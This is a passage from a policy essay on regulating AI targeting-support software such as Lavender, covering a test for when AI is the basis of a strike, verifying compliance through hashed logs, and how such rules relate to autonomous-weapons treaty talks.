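A better test might be to remove the software's output from the file and ask whether the remaining evidence would justify the attack. If the software listed the man with the phone and the reviewer only confirmed that he was male, nothing left in the file would justify the attack, so the AI was the basis. If the software drew attention to him and someone then filmed him loading rockets, the film would be enough. The remaining evidence might come from the same phone records, so the test would have to exclude anything the software had already used. The test would not treat the AI as the basis for attacking the tank, since the picture remains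 when the label is gone.

Lawmakers could also avoid the word and name the functions they object to. To protect Americans at home, the Senate bill would bar the Pentagon, with some exceptions, from using AI to give a person a threat score, map their habits or compile a targeting package on them. Those quite precise terms describe much of what Lavender reportedly does. The bill would allow the same functions for people abroad with a senior official's approval.

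### Whether anyone could check compliance

A ban on AI nominations would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count, because the same software also plans supply routes and displays the positions of friendly forces. An army could switch the nomination function off for an inspection and on again the next day. A finished target file doesn't necessarily show who or what proposed the target. The number of strikes is also poor evidence of AI use, since analysts may have prepared the targets years earlier. NOTUS found that even leaders of the House defence committees didn't know how the military was using AI in Iran.

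Logs would help if the army couldn't rewrite them later. A standard technique is to compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of a file. The army could publish the hash of each day's log while keeping the log itself secret. Years later, an inspector with security clearance could recompute the hash to check whether anyone had edited the log. But this can't reveal a nomination that nobody logged, so inspectors would still need to compare the logs with strike records and interview staff.

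States are unlikely to give foreign inspectors that access, so an international rule would depend mostly on national oversight, leaks and investigations after a strike. This is a weaker objection than it seems, because much of the law of war has no routine inspections either, and the world learned of Lavender from officers who talked to journalists. But the problem is worse for a halt than for a duty to keep records, because a state that believes complying would slow it down has a reason to suspect that its enemy is cheating.

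### Whether a separate track would delay rules on autonomous weapons

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons have reason to worry about a second set of talks. Small foreign ministries would probably send the same few diplomats to both, and a government that dislikes binding rules could use each set of talks as an excuse to delay the other.

But the existing delay has other causes. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained after the November conference that states had agreed to go on talking "for the 14th year". Decision support was barely on the agenda for most of that time. The obstacle in November was the consensus rule. Adding decision support to the Geneva mandate would also require consensus, giving opponents another chance to refuse.

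A second track already partly exists. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) treats the UN exchanges as a new forum on military AI, and *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin) describes how the subject spread across many intergovernmental bodies in 2025. Article 36 and Human Rights Watch want both a treaty on autonomous weapons and separate action on targeting software, which seems reasonable.

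The two sets of talks need to agree on what counts as human intervention, because both the Geneva text and any later rule on decision support will depend on it. The Geneva negotiators could rule out nominal approvals within their current mandate by specifying that an approval counts only if the person giving it has the information, time and authority to refuse. States could then work out the rest of the rules for target recommendations in the General Assembly, where no single government can block a text, although its resolutions aren't binding.
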